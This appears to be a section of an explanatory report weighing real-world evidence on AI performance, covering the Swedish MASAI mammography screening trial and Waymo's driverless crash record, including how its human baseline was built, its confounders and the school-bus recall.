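The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest clinical evidence for using AI to read medical images, because it randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, which helped fund the trial, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

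*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 105,934 women, half of them assigned to each kind of reading. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The count relies on following up the women rather than on a second expert's opinion of the scan.

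HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial tested whether using AI was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it wasn't. Whether it was better is uncertain because, allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more.

The evidence on detection is clearer. Radiologists with AI detected 29% more cancers, according to earlier results cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, is

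detected / (detected + interval)

epocrates, a medical reference service, gives 73.8% for ordinary reading. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, ordinary reading must have detected about 4.96. An increase of 29% brings this to 6.40, so sensitivity with AI works out at 6.40 / (6.40 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists didn't find more cancers simply by recalling more healthy women.

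The benefit may still be smaller than the higher detection rate suggests. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they might have been harder to treat, and a few might never have caused harm.

The trial also doesn't measure how well the AI detects cancer on its own, because it randomised women between two ways of organising the work. Suppose radiologists find 74 of 100 cancers, and an AI working alone would find 60. If seven of those 60 are among the 26 that the radiologists miss, and the radiologists recognise them after the AI marks them, the team finds 81. The AI would then improve the result despite being worse than the radiologists at finding cancer. An excellent AI could also fail to improve the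 result, if tired radiologists dismiss the tumours it marks.

A trial of the AI alone would need the AI to make the final decision for one group. MASAI's design is more useful to a health service choosing how to run its screening, since the service plans to keep its radiologists. The Swedish system was also tested in the work it was meant to do, unlike the chest X-ray model that had learned to recognise hospitals.

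### Waymo's crash record

The best case for superhuman performance outside a benchmark comes from driving. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have to recognise what is around them and choose how to move in response, for hours at a time, in ordinary traffic.

Waymo publishes its crash figures with data that outsiders can use to check them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower, which corresponds to about three crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

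| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

These counts include crashes that the other driver caused. About half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

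Waymo's lead is large enough that it could still be ahead even if the human baseline were quite inaccurate. A group of human drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to do better than Waymo on the same streets.

### How the human rate was matched

A fair comparison needs crash data for human drivers doing the same kind of driving. Waymo starts with police and mileage records from the counties where it operates, and keeps only those for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most.

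Weighting human crash rates by where a robotaxi fleet drives can reverse a result. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6, or 2.8. If the fleet does 75% of its driving downtown, the human rate for the same mix is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6, or 5.0. A fleet with three crashes per million miles therefore has a crash rate about 7% higher than people's before the weighting and 40% lower after it.

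Waymo also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A fleet's crash rate has to be compared with the second figure, because the first would make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

The most debatable step is the adjustment for unreported crashes. Police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with it.

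The method has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, and the newer figures extend the same analysis. But Waymo researchers developed much of the method, so an independent comparison is valuable.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) in July 2026. The researchers read the reports that operators must file with the government. Operators had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the incidents met this standard.

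IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75%, allowing for chance alone. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

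Judging what a reasonable person would report adds some uncertainty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply written rules to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8% as at least possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the institute's study. If Teoh and colleagues had been that much more inclusive for Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been about 60%. But many drivers don't report crashes that they should, so the human rate in this comparison is probably too low.

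### Empty cars and other confounders

Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Jang compared crashes serious enough to meet an objective threshold, such as an airbag opening. Somebody was injured in 28.1% of those involving driverless cars and 65.6% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 43.8%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the first two figures, though trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

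This doesn't undermine the main result, because it concerns how bad crashes are once they happen. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also 82% less frequent for Waymo.

Researchers often treat a towed car as a sign of a serious crash, but operators of driverless cars collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, for example because of a broken sensor. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. This difference doesn't mean that the driverless cars were five times as badly damaged.

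Waymo's fleet is newer than the average car, and many new cars brake automatically, but this explains little of Waymo's lead. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

The human crash rate includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic, but it doesn't establish that a Waymo car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, which would be needed to calculate their crash rate. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in simulation, which has the limits described earlier for robots.

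### Too few miles for deaths

A record of 271.3 million miles is still too short to compare death rates. If an event hasn't occurred in n miles, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile. A fleet with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles could therefore have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. The American average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a record with no fatal crashes would barely distinguish the fleet from ordinary drivers.

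Waymo acknowledges this and doesn't report deaths separately. The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, because much of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death. But rare fatal crashes could have different causes. For example, a software fault that made every car ignore one unusual kind of barrier would not show up in the injury figures until a car hit that barrier at speed.

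### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to the company about a letter citing 19 incidents.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars therefore hadn't simply failed to see the buses. Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

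NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

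Five cars with human drivers also passed the same bus. The driverless car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistants presumably also correct cars that would otherwise have made mistakes, which improves the cars' crash rate. The crash figures therefore cover cars and assistants together, much as MASAI's cover AI and radiologists, and this can make it hard to tell whose perception a record of use measures.

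On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the software update. Those later incidents show that the update had not ended the problem. They don't establish that the cars had become worse, because the fleet was driving more miles and people in Austin had begun to watch for the problem.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that no collision occurred in the incidents up to January 2026, and that Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Both may be true, but the crash rate would still not show that the cars pass school buses illegally. A car can do so hundreds of times before a child steps out in front of it, and until then those miles are recorded as crash-free.

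Waymo's cars have also hit people, and NHTSA is investigating a crash on 23 January 2026 in which one struck and injured a child near an elementary school. One such crash is compatible with a rate far below that of human drivers, who would have had 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the miles Waymo has driven.

### Why the cars crash less

The cars may be safer because they perceive the road better than people do, or because they perceive it about as well but rule out drunk driving, speeding and phone use. Either explanation is consistent with an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles, so the rate alone does not establish superhuman perception.

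Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Not hitting the vehicle ahead mostly takes attention and a safe distance. Jang found that driverless cars were standing still in 65% of their same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This fits cautious driving at least as well as exceptional eyesight, and may also partly reflect how often taxis stop to let people in and out.

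Waymo also describes simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more relevant here because avoiding a crash that another driver has started takes quick perception and control, while not starting one may require only ordinary, lawful driving. The figure does depend on how faithfully Waymo reconstructed the crashes.

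### Outside the approved conditions

Waymo's record covers a small part of the driving that people do. According to Quartz (2026), its cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The published comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. A licensed driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and usually drive it out of the airport without a collision, but Waymo's figures include no comparable driving.

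They also don't apply to other companies' cars. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the others don't publish their mileage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system demonstrated six of the 14 driving skills tested and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's success therefore shows that a machine can drive more safely than people, but it doesn't show that self-driving software generally does.

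Weather also limits Waymo's comparison. The cities in it get hardly any snow, so neither Waymo's crash rate nor the human one includes driving in snow. More miles in Phoenix will make the estimate for Phoenix more precise, but Waymo will have to drive its cars where it snows to find out how they compare with human drivers in those conditions.
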